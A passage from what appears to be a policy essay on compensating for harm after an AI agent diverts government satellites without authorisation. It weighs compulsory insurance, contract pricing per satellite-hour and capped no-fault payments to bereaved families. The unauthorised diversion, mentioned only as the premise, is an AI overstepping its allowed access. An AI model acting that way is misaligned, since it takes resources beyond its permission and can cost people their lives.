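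Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available when a small supplier cannot pay. US law already requires companies with space launch licences to carry insurance or show that they can cover claims from outsiders. The amount required is based on an estimate of the largest probable loss, up to $500 million. The government may cover further claims up to a higher limit, if Congress provides the money. Insurers can estimate where a rocket's wreckage might fall, but they have almost no record of losses from AI agents. A flaw in one widely used model could also produce hundreds of claims in the same week, leaving an insurer with too few unaffected customers whose premiums could cover the losses. Insurers might therefore have to set premiums largely by guesswork. Insurance also pays only when someone is liable, so it would not help the families unless the law on liability changed too.

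Contractual compensation is the easiest to arrange because the partners can agree on it without new legislation. They could set a price for each satellite-hour wrongly taken, as with the compensation proposed for commercial operators who lose service to government priorities. Two satellites taken for six hours would cost 12 times the hourly price, and the ministry would not need to prove what it might have seen. But a contract normally protects only the people who sign it, so the families would get nothing even though the ministry was paid.

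The partners could meet much of that objection by promising in the same agreement to pay outsiders a fixed sum for deaths linked to an unauthorised diversion, with no proof of fault required and a lower standard for causation. They could then recover the money from the supplier if it had broken its contract. Finance ministries would dislike an open-ended promise, so it would need a cap, and someone would have to decide which deaths were closely enough linked to the diversion. The partners would also have to waive their immunity for these payments, or the families would depend on the partners' goodwill to be paid.
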